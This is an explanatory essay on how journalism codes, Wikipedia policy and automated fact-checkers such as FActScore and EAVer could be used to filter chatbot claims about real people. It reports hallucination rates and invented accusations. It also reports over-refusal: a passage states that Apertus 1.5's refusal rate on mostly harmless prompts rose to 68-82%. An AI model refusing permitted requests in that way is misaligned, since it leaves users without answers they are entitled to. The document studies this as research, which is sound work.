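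### What three journalism codes require before publication

A newsroom can check a story before anyone reads it. The BBC, Britain's main public broadcaster, published new guidelines in June 2025 that took effect on 1 September, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*. The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) enforces a code for British newspapers and magazines that have signed contracts with it. The Editors' Code of Practice Committee's *The Code in full* is the current text and dates from January 2025.

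The American code is voluntary. Members of the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ) approved a revision in October 2026 with 93% in favour, as SPJ Colorado's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026) reports. The revision replaced the 2014 text, whose requirements appear in the table, and covers machine-generated content and fairness in reporting allegations, among other subjects.

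| Duty | BBC | IPSO Editors' Code | SPJ, 2014 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Achieve "due accuracy", which depends on the subject and type of programme | Take care not to publish inaccurate, misleading or distorted information | Verify information before releasing it, and use original sources where possible |
| Attribution | Tell the audience what it safely can about an anonymous source, especially one making serious allegations | Distinguish clearly between comment, conjecture and fact | Identify sources clearly |
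| Reply | Offer one to people facing significant criticism or allegations of wrongdoing | Give a fair opportunity to reply to significant inaccuracies, when reasonably called for | Seek out people so that they can respond to criticism or allegations |
| Correction | Correct serious factual errors quickly and explain what was wrong | Correct significant errors promptly and with due prominence | Correct errors promptly and prominently |

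The BBC's duties on anonymous sources and corrections come from the summary in The Trust Project's *British Broadcasting Corporation*.

The codes differ most on the right of reply. The BBC's *Guidance* (2025) on the subject treats an offer to reply as a way to check facts and as a matter of fairness, which the British broadcasting regulator also requires. The reply can be an interview, a written statement or notes from a phone call, as long as the programme reflects it fairly. The IPSO code is weaker, since its reply clause concerns inaccuracies and no clause expressly requires a newspaper to contact someone before accusing them. A newspaper that doesn't ask may still publish an error that a phone call would have prevented.

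None of these duties forbids an accurate accusation because it sounds bad. The IPSO code expressly protects the freedom to be partisan, to shock and to be satirical. It restricts tone in one respect, by forbidding prejudicial or pejorative references to characteristics such as a person's race, religion or disability. A newspaper can still report that a disabled politician took bribes, as long as it doesn't mock the disability.

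### Which of these duties a chatbot can perform

A chatbot can do some of the verification, such as searching for an original document, comparing its answer with the document and checking that both concern the same person. It cannot read a courthouse file that is not online, and it can rarely judge a witness as well as a reporter who has met them. If it cannot get the evidence, it can leave out the claim.

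Attribution is easier. A chatbot can name the newspaper that made an allegation, give the date, and keep "police charged her" separate from "she did it". The source must exist, unlike the Washington Post article that ChatGPT cited against Jonathan Turley.

The duty to ask the person concerned for a response suits a chatbot least. A user expects an answer in seconds, and the person may be asleep or impossible to identify. AI agents can send emails, but contacting the person could expose the user. A tenant who asks whether a landlord has a record of violence would not want the chatbot to ask the landlord. If thousands of users asked about the same celebrity, the requests for comment would become a nuisance.

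A chatbot can look for a response that the person has already published and include it. Wikipedia allows editors to cite people's own websites for their denials. But this works only for accusations that the person has heard about. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had never denied murdering his sons, because the false accusation first appeared in a ChatGPT response. A reporter could have phoned him and learned that his sons were alive. A filter that treated the absence of a denial as support for an accusation would make its worst mistakes with invented accusations like this one.

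A chatbot can partly make up for this by not being the first to publish a serious allegation. If it repeats only accusations that a newsroom has investigated, it can use any reply the newsroom obtained from the accused person. The newsroom may not have asked for a reply, so the chatbot should check the article for this where possible.

The developer is responsible for correcting a chatbot's errors. A newspaper can print a correction where the same readers are likely to see it, but a chatbot's error may have reached one person in a conversation that has ended. If the developer still has the conversation, it could add a correction there, which would be a reasonable equivalent of IPSO's "due prominence" requirement. It would also have to keep the error out of future answers.

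The August 2026 draft of the SPJ code, quoted in CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026), holds journalists responsible for their work "regardless of the tools and technology used". Nicholas Diakopoulos, who advised the committee on AI, thinks some journalists may be comfortable having a program write an article from material they gathered, but they remain responsible for the result. When a member of the public uses a chatbot directly, no journalist can take that responsibility, so it falls to the developer.

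### True facts that editors hold back

So far, a truth filter has looked much closer to editorial practice than a tone filter has, but neither is adequate for private facts. In each of the five invented examples below, the fact is true and well supported.

| Fact | How it sounds | What an editor would usually do | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A building inspector's home address | Neutral | Leave it out | Privacy and safety |
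| A singer's recovery from an illness she has kept private | Favourable | Leave it out | Privacy |
| The name of a woman who survived a rape | Neutral | Leave it out | Protection of victims |
| A minister's conviction for corruption | Unfavourable | Publish it | Public interest |
| A shopkeeper's fine for shoplifting 20 years ago | Unfavourable | Leave it out, or remove the name from an old story | Elapsed time and little public interest |

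A truth filter would pass all five, which matches the editor's decision only for the minister. A tone filter would match the editor's decision only for the shopkeeper, and only by accident, since it would block the minister's conviction for the same reason.

Wikipedia does not allow postal addresses, phone numbers or email addresses for living people, even accurate ones. It gives full birth dates only if reliable sources have published them widely or the person evidently doesn't mind. If the person complains, or is barely well known enough for an article, editors should normally give only the year. The policy's standard for including personal information is "higher than mere existence of a reliable source". That standard is useful for chatbots too, because they can find an address on one page and a daily routine on another and combine them for a stalker.

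The IPSO code protects people's homes, health and correspondence. It also restricts naming the relatives of accused people, publishing details of a child's private life because a parent is famous, and giving excessive detail about a method of suicide. An editor may override some of these protections in the public interest, for instance to expose a crime, protect public health or stop someone from misleading the public. The editor must have reasonably believed at the time that publication would serve that interest and be proportionate to it. Overriding protections for children under 16 requires an exceptional reason.

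The code puts an asterisk on the clauses that allow a public interest exception, and the accuracy clause has none. A newspaper might therefore justify revealing that a minister had hidden a serious illness, but it could not use the public interest to excuse carelessness about whether the minister was ill. Editors have to consider accuracy and privacy separately, and a claim about a person needs to pass both tests.

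Editors can disagree about whether to name a victim even when they agree on the facts. The IPSO code forbids identifying a victim of sexual assault unless there is adequate justification and the law allows it. Wikipedia's editors had to decide a similar question after the rape and murder of a trainee doctor at a hospital in Kolkata in August 2024. The Signpost (2024), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, summarises the debate. Supporters of naming her argued that making her story known would help campaigns against violence towards women. Opponents argued that naming her would endanger and distress her family, colleagues and supporters. Editors also disagreed about whether leaving out the name would be censorship. Measuring tone would not have helped either side, because a name has no tone.

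### Reviewing old crime stories

A short newspaper report of a minor offence used to become hard to find within a few weeks. Now an employer can find it 20 years later by searching for the person's name. The report may still be accurate, but the reason for publishing it has usually weakened.

The Boston Globe began a programme called Fresh Start in January 2021 to deal with such stories. People who appear in old coverage can ask the newspaper to review it. A committee considers how serious the incident was and how long ago it happened, and sets a higher bar for public figures. The Globe can add new information, remove the person's name or make the story harder to find through search engines. Adding information suits someone whose charges prosecutors later dropped, because it makes the record more complete. Removing a name suits an old and trivial offence better, although it makes a true story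 less informative.

Later that year the Associated Press, an American news agency, addressed the problem before publication. It stopped naming suspects in brief reports of minor crimes because it seldom covered how the cases turned out. Readers still learn about the crime, and a suspect who is later acquitted doesn't have to ask anyone to change the archive.

The BBC is much more reluctant to alter what it has published. Under its *Guidance* on removing online content, editors should remove or hide permanent material, particularly news, only "in exceptional circumstances". They presume that freedom of expression and the public's right to information will usually outweigh a person's wish to be forgotten, and they consider seven questions when weighing a request. This approach protects the historical record and makes it harder for powerful people to erase a scandal, but it also leaves more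 people publicly linked to a minor offence for life.

Both approaches can give the same answer for Hallworth. Her clients have a strong interest in knowing about the forgery while she still inspects buildings, but that interest would shrink if she left the profession and decades passed. A fine for shoplifting when she was 19 would never have had much to do with her work. A tone score cannot track how her clients' interest changes, because the forgery would sound just as bad in 2045 as it does now.

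A chatbot can unintentionally undo an editor's decision to remove a name from a story. If the model was trained on the story before the newspaper removed the name, it may still connect the name with the offence, much as other websites kept displaying the Seigenthaler hoax after Wikipedia had replaced it. Searching for the current version would help, provided the model used it and did not add the name from memory. A developer could also require a live source for any old minor offence, so that the model would not repeat a fact that was no longer in a newspaper's archive or available elsewhere.

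### When the press is incomplete or wrong

Wikipedia and newsrooms both rely heavily on what others have published, which favours people whom the press covers well. To qualify for a Wikipedia article, a person needs significant coverage in reliable, independent sources, and an accomplished person may lack this because journalists ignored their field or community. In 2020 Stephen Harrison argued in Slate that Wikipedia's "rules-based view of neutrality may not be as neutral as it seems", as The Signpost's *In the media* (2020) reports. One of his examples was an attempt to delete the article on Anna Gifty Opoku-Agyeman, a young Ghanaian-American economist.

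For a chatbot, this bias affects accusations as well as recognition. If one newspaper wrongly accuses a celebrity, others will probably publish the denial and the correction. A private person may have appeared in the press only once, on the day of an arrest. If a court later acquitted them and no reporter attended, a system that relied on newspapers would find reports of the arrest but not of the acquittal. Wikipedia's rule on people without a conviction limits the damage, but it also excludes some accurate accusations.

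Requiring several sources helps only if they are independent. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that newspapers each get a certain kind of accusation wrong 5% of the time. If two newspapers investigate separately and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in 0.25% of cases (0.05 × 0.05). If the second copies the first, the figure stays at 5%, however many other newspapers copy it too. A program that counts web pages would treat both situations the same.

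The sources may have copied from Wikipedia. Its policy warns editors about circular reporting, in which a publication repeats an unsupported claim from a Wikipedia article and an editor then cites that publication as proof. Chatbots can start a similar loop when a website publishes their inventions as fact, as apparently happened with the quotation attributed to Reuben Binns. Another chatbot that found the website could then cite it as a source for the invented claim.

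There are good reasons to supplement the press, but the alternatives are often worse. Wikipedia bans most self-published sources about living people, including blogs and social media posts by others, because anyone can write them and usually nobody checks them. Accepting them would allow biographies of more people the press neglects, but it would also let more malicious people cite such sources for harmful claims about others. Wikipedia does accept people's own websites for some facts about themselves, if the material isn't unduly self-serving.

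A chatbot's developer could reasonably be more flexible than Wikipedia about court records. Using a record to accuse somebody is risky because the name may belong to another person. It is much safer to use a record to show that a court acquitted the person named in an old news report, since a mistake would at worst give someone an undeserved benefit of the doubt. That could still harm a person who relied on the answer, such as a parent choosing a childminder, so the record has to match on more than the name. A court record may be the only available evidence of how a case ended if the press reported only the arrest.

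## Checking biographies claim by claim

Wikipedia's volunteers and newspaper editors check claims by hand, but chatbots produce far too many claims for that. Researchers have tried to automate the checking, and many of them began with biographies, which consist mostly of facts that someone can look up. Their systems are the nearest thing to a working truth filter, and several studies have measured how often they make errors.

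### How FActScore works

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed a way to score a biography. A language model first splits the text into *atomic facts*, short sentences that each contain one piece of information. For each fact, a program retrieves passages from a chosen source, which in their study was Wikipedia. Another model then reads the passages and labels the fact as supported or not. The score is the share of facts that the source supports:

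score = supported facts / all facts

Suppose a chatbot writes: "Ines Hallworth is a building inspector with a doctorate in engineering. In 2019 a court convicted her of forgery and bribery. She grew up in Leeds." The checker can search a court register and a professional register that lists inspectors' qualifications.

| Atomic fact | Evidence | Label | Actually true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallworth is a building inspector | The professional register lists her | Supported | Yes |
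| Hallworth has a doctorate in engineering | Her entry lists no degree | Not supported | No |
| A court convicted Hallworth of forgery in 2019 | The court register lists the conviction | Supported | Yes |
| A court convicted Hallworth of bribery in 2019 | The court register lists only the forgery | Not supported | No |
| Hallworth grew up in Leeds | None found | Not supported | Yes |

The biography scores 2/5, or 40%, although three of the five facts are true. A filter based on these labels would remove the claims about the doctorate, the bribery and Leeds. It would keep the forgery claim, which a tone filter would suppress.

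Splitting the text helps because a sentence can be partly true, like the one about Hallworth's convictions. Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

FActScore gives every fact the same weight, so a wrong home town lowers the score as much as an invented murder conviction. That may be acceptable for comparing models, but a developer who wants to protect people would also need to estimate how serious each claim is.

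### Scores for rare and well-known people

In 2023 Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia articles, and paid freelancers to check the facts. ChatGPT scored 58% for accuracy, the older InstructGPT 42%, and Perplexity, which searched the web before answering, 71%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known.

Those models are long obsolete. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which is also old now, on the same list of people in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025). About 94.5% of the facts in GPT-4o's 100-word biographies were correct. Part of the improvement may come from the checking method, because Zhao and colleagues accepted evidence from the whole web, while Min and colleagues used only Wikipedia.

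In 500-word biographies, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 90.5%. Zhao and colleagues tested whether early mistakes caused later ones by putting an error into the first sentence, but the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before. They concluded that the model starts with the facts it is most reliable on and then runs out of them. A developer could therefore prevent some false claims by asking for shorter answers, though these leave out more accusations and praise.

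Many of the errors in the 2023 study sounded neutral or flattering. Perplexity named the baseball player Eric Hacker as his league's Pitcher of the Year, when he had been Pitcher of the Week. It also gave the wrong date for when the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen. A tone filter would pass both claims. Citations did not help find such errors, because Perplexity cited sources for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

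### The accuracy and cost of later checkers

Checking one biography by hand cost Min and colleagues about $4. The best versions of their automated checker estimated a system's average score to within two percentage points. But an average can be right even if many of the individual labels are wrong, because a true claim marked as unsupported cancels out a false one marked as supported. A filter has to get each label right. ChatGPT labelled individual claims more accurately than the rival model, but most of its mistakes were marking unsupported claims as supported.

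In 2024 researchers at Google introduced SAFE, which checks facts against Google search results. SAFE first rewrites each fact to make sense by itself, for example by replacing "the film" with the film's title, and then runs five searches. Zhao and colleagues compared their own system, BAFE, with SAFE and FActScore on 786 facts from biographies. BAFE looks at a Wikipedia page first and runs a single web search only if the page doesn't support the fact.

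| System | Agreement with human checkers | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

Few users would wait seven minutes for an answer, though a developer could save time by checking many facts at once. Extra searches did not make SAFE more accurate than BAFE. They often returned the same pages, and irrelevant results sometimes misled the model that gave the verdict.

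Agreement with people can make a checker look better than it is. If 90% of the claims in a set are true, a checker that passes every claim will agree with people 90% of the time. Some later studies therefore report the share of unsupported claims that a checker wrongly passes.

By that measure the results are much worse. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on nearly 7,000 human-labelled claims. SAFE passed 66% of the unsupported claims and FActScore passed 47%. An earlier system called VeriFastScore and the researchers' own system, EAVer, did best, each passing about 36%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 42% without searching. The claims covered many subjects. None of the systems used a leading model from late 2026, so a newer checker might do better.

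EAVer's main advantage is that it needs few searches, about three per answer compared with 16 for VeriFastScore and 107 for SAFE. It groups claims about the same subject, searches only when its confidence in one of them is low or medium, and keeps notes that it can reuse for later claims.

The system in *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits only complicated sentences. The researchers argue that splitting can change a claim's meaning or remove context the checker needs. On biographies, the system's balanced accuracy was between 74% and 77%, depending on the model used. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported sentences, so random guessing would score 50%.

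Splitting answers into separate facts may cause fewer errors than Wang and colleagues suggest. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers examined 410 facts that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one misrepresented the original text, and another 13 were hard to understand without it. However, individually accurate facts can still give a false impression together.

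### Facts about a namesake

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found that a version of the model Llama 2 had merged two men named Dick Hanley into one biography, with the birth year of a swimmer (1936) and the death year of an American football coach (1970). FActScore gave this biography 100%, because Wikipedia supports every fact in it for one Dick Hanley or the other.

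Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia, and gave models search results about those people. Their revised scoring method, D-FActScore, first groups all the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia article that best matches the group and checks every fact in the group against that article only. Under this rule, the swimmer's birth and the coach's death cannot both count as supported.

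When people did the checking, the Llama model's average score fell from 94.8% to 78.4%, and ChatGPT's fell from 98.3% to 92.1%. ChatGPT's biographies made it clearer when they were describing two different people. An automated version of D-FActScore missed some cases where facts about different people were mixed together, and gave the Llama model 86.4%. These models are old, but the fault in the original scoring method doesn't depend on which model wrote the biography.

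This is the error that linked the technology expert Jeffery Battle to another man's terrorism. D-FActScore can correct it on Wikipedia because editors have already given each person a separate article. Chiang and Lee point out that on the open web, a checker would first have to sort the pages by person. They give the example of a doctoral student who has a LinkedIn profile and whose name appears on several academic pages. The student's own website might link to the right pages, but a newspaper report of a conviction rarely links to anything that identifies the defendant beyond doubt.

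### True facts arranged to mislead

Suppose a chatbot writes: "In March 2019 a block of flats that Hallworth had inspected burned down. In June a court convicted her of forging inspection certificates." Both sentences are true, but the forged certificates were for other buildings, and the fire was caused by an electrical fault that no inspector could have seen. Many readers would conclude that her forgery led to the fire, yet a checker that takes the sentences one at a time would pass both.

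Chiang and Lee acknowledge this problem but do not test for it. Their example is a sentence that says Tokyo has 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. The word "because" makes the false causal claim explicit, so a checker could extract it. The sentences about Hallworth contain no such word. Min and colleagues likewise warn that FActScore may not suit human writing that deceives by implication.

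A developer could have a model list what an ordinary reader would conclude from the whole passage, then check those conclusions as separate claims. D-FActScore does something similar for one kind of conclusion, that all the facts concern the same person. The fire example would need a broader version, which might also produce conclusions that few readers would draw. Treating all of those as claims would make the filter block many harmless passages.

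Leaving facts out can mislead too. FActScore measures only whether the facts in a biography have support, so an account of Hallworth's career that omitted the forgery could score 100%. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that correctly says she lost her place in the line of succession, but never explains how she got it back and became queen. They recommend reporting how often a model declines to answer and how many facts it gives, alongside the score. Readers could use these numbers to spot a model that gives very little information, but not one that replaces every unfavourable fact with a favourable one.

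### Missing and outdated evidence

Min and colleagues examined 30 claims from Perplexity that their checkers had marked as unsupported, and found that Wikipedia directly contradicted only 13. Wikipedia should have mentioned another seven if they were true. One of these was that the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities. His article doesn't mention donations, but that is weak evidence that he never made any, since Wikipedia's editors may not have thought them worth including.

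Relying on a single page makes the problem worse. Zhao and colleagues found that FActScore rejected the true statement that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The statement came from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, and FActScore checked it only against Flaherty's article, which does not name the film's director.

A checker can use a third label, "unproven", for claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes. This would be useful for a chatbot, which could correct a refuted claim but might only say that it found no information about an unproven one. Current systems are not very good at telling refuted claims from unproven ones. On a set of 2,468 sentences, ElementCheck's balanced accuracy was 74% with two labels and 57% with three, although random guessing would also drop, from 50% to 33%. In their main results, Wang and colleagues follow an earlier study's protocol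 and count refuted and unproven sentences together.

Evidence also becomes outdated. The search results in Chiang and Lee's experiment came from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A checker using that copy today would reject a true report of Hallworth's 2019 conviction. If an appeal court overturned the conviction in 2021, a checker using a 2020 copy would support a claim that readers would take to mean she still has a criminal record. For claims about convictions, jobs, marriages and deaths, a checker should therefore record the date of its evidence and look for anything newer.

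### Verdicts based on wording

A system meant to check claims against evidence may learn to ignore the evidence. Many researchers trained fact-checking models on FEVER, a dataset released in 2018 of claims that people wrote by rewording or altering sentences from Wikipedia. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Tal Schuster and colleagues trained a classifier on FEVER's claims without the evidence. It still predicted about 62% of the verdicts correctly, compared with the third expected from random guessing among the three labels.

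The classifier could do this because people had often written false claims by negating true ones, so phrases such as "did not" and "yet to" tended to appear in refuted claims. Schuster and colleagues then built a test in which each claim appeared once with supporting evidence and once with refuting evidence, so the wording no longer helped. Models trained on FEVER did much worse on this test, even with access to the evidence.

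A checker with this fault filters claims by wording, even if its developer meant it to filter them by truth. A checker that had learned to distrust "did not" might reject "Brian Hood did not pay the bribes", which is true and clears him. People usually deny accusations with a negative sentence, so this fault could suppress the statements that a falsely accused person most needs others to read.

Modern language models can check facts without training on FEVER, but they have a different weakness. Without special training or access to a search engine, the small model Qwen3-8B passed about 90% of the unsupported claims in Zheng and colleagues' tests. It seems to have accepted almost anything plausible. To correct this, the researchers trained EAVer partly on pairs of verdicts based on the same evidence, one right and one wrong. In 405 pairs the mistake was passing an unsupported claim, and in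 389 it was rejecting a supported one, so EAVer couldn't do well in this training just by rejecting more claims.

Developers can test their checkers by changing the evidence while keeping the claim the same. For example, they could check the bribery claim against the real court register and then against an altered copy that includes a bribery conviction. If the verdict is the same both times, the checker isn't using the register.

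### What a model can tell about its own knowledge

Checking biographies would take less work if models did not invent claims. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on such errors for models that have only learned to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. Later training can teach it to decline, but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing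 always scores at least as well as admitting ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues want the most widely used tests to stop rewarding guesses. For example, suppose a wrong answer cost three points. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − 3(1 − *p*)

This is positive only if *p* is above 75%, so the model would do better to decline when *p* is lower. Developers could require more certainty for a murder accusation than for a birthday by setting a larger penalty for a false accusation.

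To decline at the right times, a model has to estimate *p*. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity contains information about whether its answer is correct. The features for familiar names that Anthropic and Ferrando's team found are less useful for estimating *p*, because they indicate that a model has information about someone, not that it has evidence for a particular claim. Hood's name was probably familiar to ChatGPT because of the bribery scandal, but ChatGPT still got his part in it wrong.

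Zheng and colleagues found a similar problem in EAVer, which rates its confidence in each claim before checking it. Its final verdicts were right for 85% of high-confidence claims, 80% of low-confidence claims and only 67% of those in between. The researchers suggest that the middle group contains claims that seem familiar and lead to vague searches. A search about Einstein's Nobel Prize, for instance, finds pages that mention both 1921, the year of the award, and 1922, when he received it. Low-confidence claims often contain unusual names, which are easier to search for.

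### How often current models guess

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in many fields. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, its "hallucination rate" is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives late October 2026 rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. In November the firm reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

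These rates are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 59%, it gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 questions. At a rate of 4%, it would give about two wrong answers and decline 38. The rates also don't measure how often a model invents claims about private individuals, since AA-Omniscience does not focus on them.

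A low rate isn't enough to make a model useful. The lowest rate on the results page *All evaluations* is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably declines most questions. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports accuracy, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest on that page, at 67%. In the firm's overall index of model ability, accuracy on this test counts for 10% and avoiding wrong guesses for 5%. This weighting is a modest version of the change Kalai and colleagues want.

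The wording of a question also affects whether a model challenges a false premise. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, made up more than 60,000 terms, events and other things, and asked six fairly small models about them. The models neither denied that the thing existed nor expressed doubt 16% of the time when asked directly whether it existed, and 33% of the time when asked what it meant. Jung and Gonen left out people's names, but the same may well apply to accusations. "How long was Hallworth's sentence for bribery?" presupposes a conviction, while "Did a court convict Hallworth of bribery?" asks whether there was one.

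### A defamation test with private people

Few developers publish tests of what their models claim about private individuals. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) did so in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, the report on the Swiss model family Apertus 1.5. They tested the models by hand in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian before release. They asked about lawsuits that never happened, and also looked for biographies with enough correct details to identify a private person but false claims about that person's life. ChatGPT's story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen was an error of this kind.

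The results varied greatly between languages and names. The models refused to write a biography in the vast majority of cases. When they did write one, they added a disclaimer or produced text that readers could not reasonably connect with a real person. Xu and colleagues give no numbers, so we can't tell how many people they asked about or compare Apertus with other models.

A model that had become more reluctant to answer in general would also do well on the biography test, so the refusals may not show that the models can recognise what they don't know. The final versions of Apertus 1.5 refuse far more than earlier versions from the same training process. On a set of prompts that seem harmful but are mostly harmless, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 4% to 82%, and the larger model's from 3% to 68%. Xu and colleagues caution that some of these prompts deserve a refusal and that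 only the trend is meaningful.

The researchers could have ruled this out by asking about private people and including accurate, unfavourable records about them in the prompt. If a model refused to report those records, it would be responding to the kind of question rather than to a lack of evidence.

### A truth filter on the same 1,000 claims

In the earlier example of 1,000 invented claims about real people, 100 were false. The perfect tone filter blocked 40 false claims and 180 true ones, so its precision was 18% and its recall 40%. A checker that catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones would block 80 false claims and 90 true ones. Its precision would be 80/170, or 47%, and its recall 80%. Of the 830 claims that users would still see, 20 would be false, or about 2%, compared with 8% for the tone filter.

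These error rates are assumptions, and real checkers can do much worse. Wang and colleagues report how many supported and unsupported sentences ElementCheck identified correctly with two models. The table applies their results to the 1,000 claims.

| Checker | False claims blocked | True claims blocked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed error rates | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 47% | 80% |
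| ElementCheck with GPT-4o-mini | 56 of 100 | 121 of 900 | 32% | 56% |
| ElementCheck with GPT-5.1 | 80 of 100 | 297 of 900 | 21% | 80% |

This is only a rough guide, because the sentences in that study covered many subjects and were labeled by whether they were supported, not whether they were true. ElementCheck with GPT-5.1 caught as many false claims as the assumed checker but wrongly flagged 33% of the true ones.

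We can work out when a checker loses its advantage. Let *h* be the share of false claims that it blocks and *g* the share of true claims that it blocks. For the tone filter these are 40% and 20%, so it blocks false claims at twice the rate of true ones. A checker is more precise than the tone filter only if

*h* / *g* > 2

This holds whatever share of the claims is false. If the checker catches 80% of the false claims but wrongly flags 40% of the true ones, its precision falls to 18%, the same as the tone filter's. If it wrongly flags only 10% of the true claims, its precision falls to 18% when it misses 80% of the false ones, but its recall drops below the tone filter's once it misses more than 60%.

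A checker can also be more precise than the tone filter and still block more true claims. This happens when it catches 80% of the false claims and flags between 20% and 40% of the true ones, as ElementCheck did with GPT-5.1. Compared with the tone filter, it blocks 40 more false claims and 117 more true ones. That is worthwhile only if releasing a false claim does, on average, at least three times as much harm as withholding a true one.

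For people with few public records, *g* could be much higher. If a checker finds no evidence about someone, it will reject every claim about them, true or false. Both *h* and *g* are then 100%, and the filter has the same effect as blocking the person's name.

The comparison also changes if we count only the false claims that sound negative, assuming these do all the damage. The tone filter blocks all 40 of them, while a checker that catches 80% misses eight. But the tone filter also blocks all 180 accurate unfavourable claims, while a checker that flags 10% of true claims blocks only 18. Compared with the tone filter, the checker would let through eight more false accusations and 162 more accurate unfavourable claims, or about 20 for each false one.

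## What a policy on claims about people should condition on

A checker only labels claims, so a developer still has to decide what its chatbot should do when a claim about Ines Hallworth has strong support, weak support or none, and whether that should depend on how bad the claim sounds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published rules that affect this decision. Some govern how the model answers, while others only limit what customers may use it for.

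### OpenAI's rules for its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and gives each rule a level of authority. No instruction from a user or developer can override a "root" rule. An explicit instruction can override a "user" rule, and context alone can override a "guideline".

The accuracy rule is at the user level. Models should make only correct factual claims. A model that isn't confident enough should search, hedge or explain that it can't give a confident answer, and it should leave out uncertain details that the answer doesn't need. This matters most when an error could do real harm, and one listed example is "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person".

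Under the root rule on privacy, a model must not give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available somewhere online. For example, the model may provide the office phone number of Toronto's mayor, but not her personal mobile number.

OpenAI also has a rule about tone, which tells models to avoid gratuitous abuse, harassment or negativity toward individuals unless a user explicitly asks for it. When a short, balding professor asks for a roast, the model should provide one. Telling a builder about Hallworth's forgery conviction is negative but not gratuitous, because it has an obvious purpose.

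Two other rules count against filtering by tone. Models should never avoid a topic solely because it is sensitive or controversial, and they should not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. A model that described Hallworth's career to a prospective client and deliberately left out the forgery would break the second rule.

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, announced in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), had a default to "encourage fairness and kindness, and discourage hate", which a model could easily take as a reason to soften someone's bad record. The version announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) put more weight on open discussion and treated no idea as inherently off limits, but kept the privacy protection. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false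 or unsupported premises, such as the one in "How long was Hallworth's sentence for bribery?"

In the 2025 text, one factor in when to express uncertainty is how badly a wrong answer could affect the user who relies on it, but the guidance doesn't mention harm to the person described. If a chatbot wrongly tells a builder that Hallworth took bribes, the builder may lose very little by hiring another inspector, while Hallworth loses the work. The rule on accuracy mentions real-world harm more generally, so a model could take her interests into account, but the guidance on uncertainty should also cover the person described.

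### Rules for users, and the rules of Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from using its services for "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation". The policies don't define defamation, which legally requires a false statement. They also forbid profiling people or distributing their private information without authorisation.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans creating or spreading "deceptive or misleading information" about a person, though it doesn't mention defamation by name. "Misleading" could cover true facts arranged to give a false impression, which a claim-by-claim checker would miss. A separate rule, which depends mainly on purpose, bans using Claude to shame, humiliate or harass individuals. It could apply to someone who posts Hallworth's real conviction under every photograph of her children. The policy also bans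 several invasions of privacy, and it exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction from its rule on impersonation.

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) sets rules for the model itself and covers Anthropic's general-access Claude models, but not all of its specialised ones. It asks Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true and to be open about its confidence. It also includes privacy among the values for Claude to weigh.

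In 2025, Google's policy guidelines for the Gemini app were meant to prevent factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. That list did not include reputation, although an invented fraud conviction can harm someone's finances by making them lose their job. Another guideline covered malicious attacks, bullying and threats.

| Rule | Applies to | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
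| OpenAI: factual claims should be correct, with more care when stakes are high | Model | Truth and support |
| OpenAI: no gratuitous negativity toward individuals | Model | Tone, unless a user asks for it |
| OpenAI: no private or sensitive information | Model | Privacy |
| OpenAI: no defamation or harassment | User | Truth for defamation, purpose for harassment |
| Anthropic: honest assertions and open uncertainty | Model | Truth and support |
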